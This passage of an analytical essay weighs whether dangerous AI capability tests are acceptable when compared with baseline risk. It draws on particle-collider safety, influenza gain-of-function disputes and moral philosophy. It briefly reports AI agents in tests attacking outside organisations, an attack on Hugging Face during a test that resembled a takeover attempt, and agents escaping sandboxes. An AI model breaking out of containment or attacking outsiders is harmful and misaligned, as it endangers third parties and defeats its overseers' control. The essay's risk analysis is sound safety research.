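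The release dilemma also affected the risk of the test itself. Wallace and colleagues had to create a dangerous version of the model to find out how dangerous it could become. They did not publish that version, but suppose somebody had stolen it. Since the original was about to become public, the theft would mostly have saved the thief the cost of retraining. But if the retrained model had turned out to be extremely dangerous, OpenAI would presumably have kept the original private, and the stolen copy would have given the thief something nobody else could get. The planned release was therefore a good baseline only if the retrained model was not extremely dangerous, which the testers could not know beforehand.

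### How each addition becomes part of the next baseline

Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open-weight releases could raise the available capabilities to a High or Critical level even if no single release made a clear difference. They recommended that developers also consider the absolute risk.

Each developer's addition becomes part of the next developer's baseline, so the baseline keeps rising. Suppose each new model adds 5% to the risk from the models already available. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the risk roughly doubles after 15 releases and is more than ten times as high after 48.

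The total risk rises by about 108%, because each of the 15 developers adds 5% to a baseline that the earlier ones have already raised. If each added 5% of the original risk instead, the total would rise by 75%.

The baseline has moved quickly. In August 2025, all the models that Wallace and colleagues had evaluated were well below the High level for hacking. About a year later, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level. A model that seemed alarming compared with those of 2025 could seem ordinary compared with Astra, though it would be just as able to break into a company.

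The same process can happen with tests. A test's risk does not automatically become permanent, because a test usually ends, while a published model remains available. But testers copy one another's methods. If one institute gives its agents open internet access, the next can say that this is normal practice and that running the agents for twice as long adds little risk. A standard that compares each test with current practice will allow both the open access and the longer run.

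One proposed remedy is to fix the baseline. Anthropic's policy does this in its definition of a model that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons. The test is whether the team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. In a note, Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A new model is therefore not exempt merely because another recent model offers the same help.

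A fixed baseline also has problems. Fewer and fewer people will be able to say what a criminal could have done with the AI of 2023, and defences have changed since then. If the limit is 5% above the original risk, the first developer could add the full 5%, and the second could then add none, even if its model is more useful.

Using the fixed reference point can also lead to forbidding something that makes no difference. If ten equally capable models can already be downloaded, keeping an eleventh private may prevent very little harm, so the present world is the right baseline for that decision. The fixed reference point is better for noticing that the ten earlier decisions together went too far. Anthropic's policy allows for both comparisons, since the company commits to saying when a model poses a significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is limited.

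### Minimal risk in research on people

Researchers who study human subjects have argued for decades about whether a baseline should depend on who is exposed to the risk. Under US federal rules (45 CFR 46.102), a study has "minimal risk" if the probable harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Minimal risk does not justify a study on its own, but it may allow an ethics board to review the study more quickly or, if further conditions hold, waive the usual consent.

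The definition leaves open whose daily life counts. When the US health department adopted the definition in 1981, it explained that it meant the daily lives of the research subjects. Under that interpretation, researchers could expose people in a dangerous neighbourhood to more risk than people in a safe one and still call the risk minimal. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the US president, recommended in 2001 that ethics boards use the risks familiar to the general population instead.

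The choice of baseline affects how risky a 1990s study in Baltimore appears. Researchers at the Kennedy Krieger Institute compared cheaper and more expensive ways of reducing the danger from lead paint in rented homes with young children. The study might seem to have added little or no risk compared with the lives of many poor children in the city, who already lived with at least as much lead, but even the partly repaired homes could be dangerous by the standard of a healthy child elsewhere. Maryland's highest court strongly criticised the study in 2001.

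The same choice arises when an AI agent might attack outsiders. A large software platform may face attempted break-ins every hour, while a small business may face few. If the baseline is each organisation's own experience, the tester is allowed to impose more risk on the platform because criminals already attack it more often. A common standard avoids this and works somewhat like a fixed reference point, since the limit does not rise for people whom others have already put in danger.

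### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists have made a much stronger comparison with existing events than AI testers can. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself and eventually destroy the Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) examined this and other fears in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. One of their main arguments was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years, often with as much energy as the collisions in the collider, without destroying it.

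The institute says that a lot of harm already happens, so a little more would be a small share of the total. Jaffe and colleagues instead said that the same kind of collision had already happened a huge number of times without disaster, so the chance of disaster per collision had to be tiny. Their comparison lowers the estimate of the added risk itself, and it doesn't require anyone to accept existing harm.

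Suppose nature had produced a million times as many similar collisions as the collider would, all harmless. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the chance of disaster over the whole experiment would be about three in a million.

The comparison works only if the natural collisions are similar enough to those in the collider. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out moving slowly. A strangelet produced by a cosmic ray hitting the stationary Moon would move fast and might break up before doing any damage. Jaffe and colleagues therefore also considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. These collisions could produce slow strangelets, which would end up in stars. If they destroyed those stars, astronomers would see far more exploding stars than they do.

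AI agents have no natural record comparable to the Moon's. The closest equivalent is public use, which has lasted only a few years and involves different safeguards, tools and instructions from those in tests. Public use is also a poor record of harm, because intrusions can go unnoticed for months. Unlike the Moon's record, which includes no disasters, the record of AI tests already includes attacks on outsiders.

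Physicists can also rely on very old collisions because the laws of physics have not changed since. AI models change every few months, and even closely related models can behave differently. For example, in AISI's invented scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than Mythos 5.1 did. A tester could not have predicted from the older model's record that the newer one would be safer.

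## When the size of the baseline is unknown

A tester can roughly estimate the baseline for ordinary crime. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert the institute surveyed expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. A baseline uncertain by a factor of about two is still usable. But Christiano's 2023 argument was about AI systems seizing power from humans, and informed people's estimates for disasters of that size differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

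### How far the estimates differ

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
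|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The survey closed before OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed the attacks of that summer, so the same people might give higher figures now.

Christiano's estimates are much higher. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In public lectures that November, which appear in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and that the chance would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He also said he had no quantitative model or comparable past events to work from, and that any number was somebody's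 subjective opinion.

According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That study covers harms such as fraud and loss of privacy as well as weapons, so some of its catastrophes are probably much less severe than extinction.

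Some of the disagreement comes from such differences in definition. A takeover that killed few people, for example, would not count in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. But definitions cannot explain Hubinger's figure. Extinction is a narrower event than the death of 10% of humanity, so it should be less likely. Yet he gives extinction within ten years a higher probability than the median expert gives the broader catastrophe by 2050.

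People also disagree about how soon AI will become very capable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts who assumed that AI would outperform top professionals in all mainly non-physical work at some point this century gave a median date of 2050. Christiano thinks there is a meaningful risk of a takeover within six to 12 months. But timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because even when the experts assumed rapid progress, their median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was only 1%. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed that many people. Christiano thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic government responses.

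Hadshar reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. For 2030, the medians were 0.35% and 0.01%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 short-term questions from the tournament and found the two groups about equally accurate, so their past accuracy does not show which group is right about AI catastrophe.

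### Why the argument favours testing most when deployment looks most dangerous

Suppose a test has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If someone puts the existing chance of catastrophe at 0.08%, the test increases it by about 0.13% in relative terms. If they put it at 15%, the relative increase is less than 0.001%. So if the added risk is fixed, the test looks easier to justify to the people who are most afraid of AI than to those who think its public use is almost harmless.

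The arithmetic is correct, since a fixed risk is a smaller part of a larger total. But it would be strange for a tester to read an alarming report about AI and conclude that tests now need less care, because whatever makes people fear a model's release usually makes them fear the test too. Christiano treats the risk from tests as significant even beside that of deployment. In the introduction to his lectures, he and Wiblin say the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would.

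This suggests a good reply on the tester's behalf. Nobody may know how dangerous a model is, but the same unknown affects both the test and the deployment, so it may cancel out. Let d be the chance that one use of the model leads to disaster. If the test involves x uses and the public makes y comparable uses, then:

share = (d × x) / (d × y) = x / y

With 1,000 test runs and 100,000 comparable public uses, the share is 1% whether d is one in a billion or one in a million. The tester doesn't need to know how dangerous the model is, only how much riskier or safer a test run is than a public use, and how many there are of each. The odd result also disappears, because anyone who raises their estimate of the danger from deployment has to raise their estimate for the test by the same factor.

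However, d cancels only if the danger of a test run and the danger of a public use rise at the same rate. A sandbox makes this unlikely. A weak model cannot get out of the sandbox, so testing it adds almost no risk. A much stronger model may be able to get out, and the tester has removed its filters and told it to attack. The public version is more dangerous too, but its filters still block some of the harm. The share may therefore be small for a weak model and large for a strong one, and before the test nobody knows which kind the model is.

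### An example with two possible models

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 95% chance that a model is mild and a 5% chance that it is dangerous. T and B are again the added risk and the baseline, here in expected disasters:

| | Probability | T | B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is mild | 95% | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| The model is dangerous | 5% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Expected values | | 0.0005 | 0.0051 | 9.8% |

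The tester might say that the share is most likely 1%, or that it averages 1.45% (95% of 1% plus 5% of 10%). But expected T divided by expected B is about 9.8%.

The right figure for total harm is 9.8%. Among 10,000 such models, 9,500 would be mild and 500 dangerous. Testing the mild ones would cause 0.0095 expected disasters, and deploying them would cause 0.95. Testing the dangerous ones would cause 5, and deploying them would cause 50. The tests would therefore add about 5.01 expected disasters to the 50.95 from deployment, or 9.8%. The average of 1.45% is lower because it gives each model equal weight, although the dangerous ones cause nearly all the harm. A rule that allowed tests to add up to 5% would permit this test if the tester averaged the shares, but forbid it if the tester compared the expected harms.

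If the chance that the model is dangerous were only 0.5%, the share would still be about 8.5%, but the expected added risk would fall from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20,000. So the share can stay nearly the same even when the tester knows little about the baseline, as the reply claims. But the tester cannot work out from the share which of these is the chance that the test will cause a disaster.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

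The figures in the example still assume that the tester has estimated each case correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a very low risk estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

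P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954 that produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers were serious scientists who knew that the stakes were high, but they had left one form of lithium out of their model of the reactions,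 and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The cosmic-ray argument for particle colliders also had a gap, because people can only ask about the danger on a planet that has survived. They would have much the same evidence even if natural collisions had destroyed most planets. The collider in New York State had been running for five years before two researchers noticed this. They corrected the argument and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion a year. The original conclusion was right, but nobody had known that when the collider started.

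Some physicists have given far lower figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which one physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that confident in a long chain of reasoning, so the true uncertainty must be much larger.

Suppose a tester calculates a 1 in 10 million chance that an agent will escape from a sandbox and do serious harm. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 200 chance that the calculation overlooks something important, and a 1 in 10 chance of serious harm if it does. The chance of serious harm is then about 1 in 2,000, or 5,000 times the calculated figure.

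Such oversights played a large part in the accidents of 2026. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the connection was open, so a precise calculation of how rarely agents break through a closed one would have been useless. An argument can also become unsound while nobody is checking it, as AISI's judgement about open internet access did when models improved.

When a risk is estimated at one in ten million, a flawed argument is more likely to have underestimated it than overestimated it, because almost any other value is higher. For most estimates, the error could just as well go either way. The possibility of error also matters much less for large estimates. If the tester estimates the deployment risk at 10%, a 1 in 200 chance of a mistake hardly changes it. The possibility of error therefore raises the added risk far more than the baseline. In the sandbox example, with a baseline of 10%, the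 added risk rises from 0.0001% to 0.5% of the baseline.

A sandbox may still be safe enough. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments. For example, the tester could also put the sandbox on a network with no physical connection to the outside. If each of the two barriers has an independent 1 in 200 chance of being faulty, the chance that both are faulty is 1 in 40,000. Even with a 1 in 10 chance of serious harm in that case, the risk is about 1 in 400,000. But if the same engineer set up both barriers from the same mistaken diagram, they are not independent, and the second may add very little protection.

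### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

In the dispute over laboratory-made influenza, experts could not agree on the added risk. A team led by the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The team wanted to find out whether the virus could naturally become able to cause a pandemic. In 2014, the US government paused funding for such research while it assessed the risks.

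*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and offered an illustrative calculation. US biosafety level 3 laboratories had four recorded accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In models, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying these figures gives a laboratory about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each year it does this work.

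They then multiplied the share of people infected in past pandemics (24% to 38%) by the world's population and by a death rate of 1% to 60% among the infected. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) corrected the result to 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths if a pandemic happened. The expected toll was 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same records. He noted that none of the four infections involved a virus, and that about 70,000 worker-years had passed without a viral infection. He then lowered his estimates of the chance of infection and the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on, to account for the precautions in his own laboratory. The table gives his steps and the main objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies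 on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

| Step | Divides the chance by | Chance after the step | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Infection, per worker-year** | | | |
| No viral infections in the US records | (starting point) | Below 1 in 70,000 | Many infections go unreported, and some approved workers spend little time in the laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Below 1 in 700,000 | No data support the figure |
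| Vaccination | About 3 | Below 1 in 2 million | Many workers in the records already had such protection |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 | Below 1 in 10 million | Same, and somebody has to notice the exposure |
| **Spread, per infection** | | | |
| Estimate for a pandemic virus | (starting point) | 5% to 60% | |
| Vaccinated, treated workers give off less virus | 100 | 0.05% to 0.6% | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
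| Quarantine | 100 | 0.0005% to 0.006% | No data support the figure, and the infection may go unnoticed |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | 2 | 0.00025% to 0.003% | Researchers chose ferrets because they predict spread in humans |

Fouchier concluded that, in a laboratory with ten workers, an infection that spread to others would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years, and he called the risk negligible.

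The two estimates for one laboratory differ by a factor of about 40 million. Three of Fouchier's round numbers (the 10 and the two 100s) account for a factor of 100,000. He acknowledged that no exact figures existed for the individual precautions but considered his assumptions conservative.

His starting point has the same weakness as a clean record in AI tests. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that, by the rule of three, no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with any rate up to 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15% a year. That is close to the 0.2% they had used.

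They also objected that precautions inside a laboratory cannot prevent accidents elsewhere. In three recent incidents, US government laboratories had sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless or uncontaminated. The sender's cabinets, vaccines and quarantine do not protect the people who receive such material. This is the kind of failure Ord and colleagues warn about, because each step in Fouchier's calculation could be right and the result could still be far too low. Even a 1% chance that the low end of the other estimate is correct would put the risk at about one pandemic in a million years per laboratory, roughly 33,000 times what Fouchier calculated.

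Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure was also uncertain. They gave reasons it might be too high, including that most such work takes place in laboratories with more than the standard level 3 precautions. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), a later assessment commissioned by the US government put the chance of an accidental pandemic from such research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year for the whole United States. That range is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure than to Fouchier's, though its upper end is 50 times its lower end.

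Fouchier also argued from existing risk. He wrote that natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. That makes the baseline about 3.3% a year. By his estimate, his laboratory would add about a billionth of that baseline. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, one laboratory would add between 0.3% and 3% of it, and ten laboratories could add as much as 30%. Even when the baseline is known well, it is little help to a tester who cannot estimate the added risk.

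If ferrets are a poor guide to humans, the altered virus is less dangerous, but the experiment is also less useful. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets are dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, but health officials who relied on the results would watch the wrong strain three times out of four. An AI tester who makes a test milder faces the same trade-off.

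### Four ways to decide without a reliable estimate

A tester who cannot settle such disputes still has to decide whether to run the test. In the example with two possible models, the tester could compare expected values, prepare for the worst plausible case, set an absolute limit on the added risk, or wait for better estimates.

#### Expected values

Under this rule, the tester weights each possibility by its probability and runs the test if they expect it to prevent more than 0.0005 disasters on average. The rule uses all the information the tester has, but it makes the decision depend on the estimate of a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, which may be little more than a guess. If the estimate were 0.5%, the test would have to prevent only a tenth as much harm to be justified.

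*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice is unavoidable, we have to use rough and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper also considers the worry that anyone could block anything by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. This reply is fair for AI in general, but less so for a single test, whose risk may really be tiny.

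#### The worst plausible case

The tester could instead assume that the model is dangerous, so that T is 0.01, and choose precautions to match. This makes sense for designing a sandbox, because the added burden of a stronger sandbox may be small compared with the harm from an escape. It has a serious drawback as a rule for deciding whether to test at all, because it treats a 5% chance of danger the same as a 0.05% chance and so could forbid many useful tests of models that turn out to be mild. People will also argue about which dangers are plausible, as they did about whether a laboratory virus could kill 60% of those it infects.

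The tester must also consider the worst case without the test, in which people deploy a dangerous model without warning. Combining the highest T with the lowest B would be a mistake, because the resulting share of 10,000% would require the model to be dangerous in the test but mild in public use.

#### An absolute ceiling

The great advantage of a ceiling on T is that the tester does not need to know B. If the ceiling were 0.0001 expected disasters, the risk of the test in the example would be five times the ceiling, whatever anyone believed about deployment. The tester could run it only after making it safer or finding good evidence that the chance of a dangerous model was below about 1%.

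The drawback of a ceiling is that it can forbid a test that would have prevented far more harm than it risked. The tester also still has to estimate T, including the risk from possible errors in the safety argument. Ord and colleagues show how demanding this can be, using the example of a collider that might destroy the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the chance that the safety argument fails and disaster follows has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for assuming such a low figure.

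Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, which the US National Institutes of Health commissioned during the funding pause, Selgelid (2016) argues that even perfect estimates would not settle how to weigh benefits against risks. He thinks decisions should reflect the public's values and willingness to take risks as far as possible. A ceiling on total risk, rather than on the risk a test adds, might rule out all testing. Most of the national security experts surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) already put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of continuing to pursue global AI leadership.

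#### Waiting for better estimates

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted the influenza experiments to stop until people without a stake in the outcome had assessed the risks. They argued that other influenza research could continue in the meantime and posed little or no danger of a pandemic. Waiting would therefore mainly hold back knowledge that only the riskier experiments could provide, and they doubted that this knowledge was worth much.

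Waiting is harder to defend when the danger outside the laboratory is growing. If a company is about to release a model, or the public already uses it, delay may allow harm that an earlier result would have prevented. The estimates may also improve only if somebody runs a test. The US assessment of the influenza research was still under way in September 2015, the year after the pause began, and a similar delay in AI could last longer than the model stays in use. If Christiano is right that there is already a material risk in the next six to 12 months, waiting a year for a better estimate could use up much of the time in which it would help. But a delay of a few weeks to check the sandbox, or to try a weaker version of the test first, may do very little harm.

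## Whether a small share of a large risk is acceptable

Even with perfect estimates, a tester would have to decide whether it matters that the test's risk is small compared with the baseline risk. It might matter because people already in great danger have less to lose from an additional danger. This is true for a catastrophe that can happen only once, but the effect is much weaker than the test's small share of the risk suggests.

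### How much a high baseline reduces the loss

Suppose B is the chance that something else will cause human extinction, and a test has an independent chance d of causing it. Humanity survives only if neither happens:

chance of survival with the test = (1 − B)(1 − d) = (1 − B) − (1 − B)d

Without the test the chance is 1 − B, so the test lowers it by (1 − B)d. The factor 1 − B is there because the test makes a difference only if humanity would otherwise have survived. With d at 0.1%, the results are:

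| B | Fall in the chance of survival | d divided by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.099 percentage points | 10% |
| 10% | 0.09 percentage points | 1% |
| 50% | 0.05 percentage points | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.01 percentage points | 0.11% |

When B rises from 10% to 50%, d divided by B falls fivefold, but the actual loss falls by less than half. With about 8 billion people alive, the loss falls from 7.2 million expected deaths to 4 million. The actual loss divided by B falls even faster than d divided by B, from 0.9% to 0.1%. It would be strange to call 4 million expected deaths negligible because they are 0.1% of a larger number.

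The discount is large only when catastrophe is nearly certain, and even then it shrinks if people reduce the danger. If testing helped bring B down from 90% to 50%, the test's own risk would lower the chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.01, a tiny loss compared with the 40-point improvement.

The loss could be smaller than the formula gives if both dangers have the same source. Suppose a test could cause a catastrophe only with a model that would also cause one if released. The test would bring the catastrophe forward, and people would lose only the time in between and the chance that somebody would have stopped the release.

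An ordinary harm caused by a test usually counts in full, even when similar harms are already common. If the public version of a model leads to 200 break-ins and a test leads to one more at a different company, that company loses as much as it would have if the other 200 had never happened.

*Radiation Protection and Moral Theory* (Sumner and Gilmour, 1995) discusses a similar discount in the debate about Sellafield, a British site that was then reprocessing nuclear fuel. By one estimate, a year's permitted releases of the radioactive gas krypton-85 could cause six fatal cancers worldwide. Some people argued that most of the victims would die of something else first. Sumner and Gilmour object that nobody can know this, since three of the six might die of other causes, or none. They are right that the possibility doesn't make the cancers disappear, but it lowers the expected number of cancer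 deaths. If each victim had a 50% chance of dying of something else first, the expected number would be three instead of six.

### Background risk and caution about money

A background risk to a cautious person's money can make them less willing to take another financial risk. In *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, Gollier and Pratt (1996) worked out when this happens. The background risk must bring no gain on average and be independent of the other risk. The person must also be risk-averse in a particular way, which Gollier and Pratt call risk vulnerability. For a risk-vulnerable person, such a background risk never makes a bad gamble worth taking.

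Not every cautious person meets this condition. Anyone who worries less about losing a given sum as they grow richer meets it, provided this decline in caution does not speed up too sharply. In symbols, the second requirement is r″ ≥ r′r, where r measures a person's aversion to small risks at a given level of wealth and the primes stand for its rates of change. The first requirement is realistic. Bacon, Conte and Moffatt cite much evidence for it from laboratory experiments and real decisions in *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population*. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Proper Risk Aversion*, had earlier studied a stricter condition, under which two independent gambles that are each undesirable are also undesirable together.

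Suppose a woman has $100,000 and values money by its logarithm, a common model of caution in which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. She will accept a coin flip that could lose her $10,000 only if the prize for winning is more than about $11,100. Now suppose she also faces a second coin flip, which she cannot avoid, that will raise or lower her wealth by $50,000. She will then accept the first flip only if the prize is more than about $12,000, because the second flip may leave her with only $50,000, and losing $10,000 would then hurt her much more.

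This applies only partly to public safety. The woman decides for herself, bears both risks and receives the prize, whereas a tester decides for strangers who may receive nothing. The risks of testing and public use may also not be independent, since both can depend on how dangerous the model is.

The effect also requires that the first loss leaves people worse off but with something still to lose. That could be true of a company that has spent its reserves recovering from one break-in, or a country whose security experts are busy with another attack. It isn't true of extinction, where a high baseline slightly reduces the loss. So Gollier and Pratt give good reason to doubt that people should generally worry less about a new risk when they already face others, but they don't show that testers should become stricter whenever the baseline rises.

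### Whether people have accepted the existing risk

Public acceptance of the baseline risk also does not excuse a test that adds a much smaller one. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, uses the term "sheer size fallacy" for the argument that people should accept a risk because they already accept a larger one. The mistake is easy to see when the two risks are not alternatives. A woman who accepts the danger of driving to work has not agreed to let her neighbour practise with a rifle in the next garden, even if the rifle is less dangerous, and if she did agree, she would face both dangers. Similarly, the risk from a test is added to the risk from public use of the model.

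In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr made a more careful attempt to learn from existing risks. He assumed that when people had lived with a technology for a long time, its risk was roughly what society would accept for its benefits. He counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station, and used this figure to judge nuclear power. Starr also estimated that people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. So even by his method, a tester could not directly compare the risk imposed on an unsuspecting company with the risks a model's users choose to take.

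Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues criticised this approach in their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). People may live with a danger because they don't know about it or cannot do anything about it, so its existence is poor evidence that they find it acceptable. In a survey that Fischhoff and others had published in 1978, 76 members of the League of Women Voters judged 30 activities and technologies, and generally thought the current risks were too high. The sample was small and far from representative, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people endorse whatever risks they live with.

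Fischhoff and colleagues also pointed out that people accept options rather than risks. Someone may choose a dangerous job that pays well over a safer one that pays badly. So no level of risk is acceptable in itself, whether measured in deaths or as a percentage of the background risk.

People do not accept all natural risks. According to Sumner and Gilmour, Britain's radiation protection board linked about 2,500 lung cancer deaths a year to radon, a natural radioactive gas, and people in the worst-affected homes received advice on how to reduce it. AI misuse is even harder to regard as an accepted risk, because most of it is crime and companies build filters to prevent it.

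### Small additions to a large harm

Asked about cancers from nuclear weapons tests, a British government minister once wrote that the fallout could cause around 25 deaths in the UK, which one might compare with about 130,000 cancer deaths a year. The 25 deaths are about 0.02% of that total. Sumner and Gilmour reply that the comparison is allowable but does not make the deaths acceptable, because any number looks small beside a large enough total. They also object that the minister compared preventable deaths with deaths that nobody could yet prevent. Sumner had used a similar comparison in an earlier book on radiation.

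A risk that is small for each person can still be worth preventing. If a gunman has vowed to kill one Londoner at random, each resident's risk is one in several million, but the police should obviously still stop him.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described several errors of this kind in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on "mistakes in moral mathematics". One is to judge an act by its share of a total. Suppose four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten people elsewhere. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's share is twenty lives, which sounds better than ten, but the ten people elsewhere die needlessly. Parfit concludes that we should judge an act by the difference it makes. For a test, that difference is the number of victims it is expected to add, however small a share of the existing risk they represent.

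Another mistake is to ignore very small chances, which add up when people take them often enough. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who disregard any chance of one in a million or less, even though each of a reactor's many components has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day.

In Parfit's best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, but the torturers together cause severe pain. Parfit thinks they all clearly act wrongly.

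Parfit then imagines that only one torturer acts, when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer presses the button once, and again nobody notices the difference. This is closer to a tester's position, because the torturer did not create the existing pain. Parfit sees no reason why it should matter whether the added harm combines with the acts of other people or with nature, so he believes this torturer also acts wrongly. He acknowledges that some people disagree.

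The disagreement matters less for AI tests than for Parfit's torturers. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles such cases better than Parfit's account. That approach suits a hacking test because a break-in is noticeable and only its probability is small. A tester can therefore count a one in a thousand chance of a break-in as a thousandth of a break-in, without deciding whether there can be harms that nobody notices.

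Parfit's examples show that a small addition to a harm matters morally, but not that making one is always wrong. His torturers benefit nobody, while a test may prevent more harm than it causes.

### People who did not agree to the risk

The people who may be harmed by a test are often not the people who benefit from it, and comparing total risks doesn't account for this. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The managers can either send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The first option means 0.9 expected deaths and the second means 10. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

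Hansson starts from the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, then asks when other considerations override it. An absolute right would forbid all driving, since every driver endangers strangers. Requiring everyone's consent would have much the same result, because any one person could stop everyone else from driving.

One might argue instead that the right does not apply when the chance of harm is small enough. Hansson cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that rights do not usually have such thresholds, since stealing a penny is still stealing. A rule that excuses any test adding only a small share of the total risk would face the same objection, and the amount of risk it allows would also grow as others create more danger.

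Hansson also rejects the rule that we may expose someone to a risk whenever the total benefit outweighs the risk, because it lets some people gain while others bear the risk. But if every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, almost all technology would have to stop. His compromise, which he calls preliminary, is that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but most people gain from a system that lets everybody drive. The system has to be fair because otherwise one class of workers could bear nearly all the danger and be only slightly better off than if they lived outside society.

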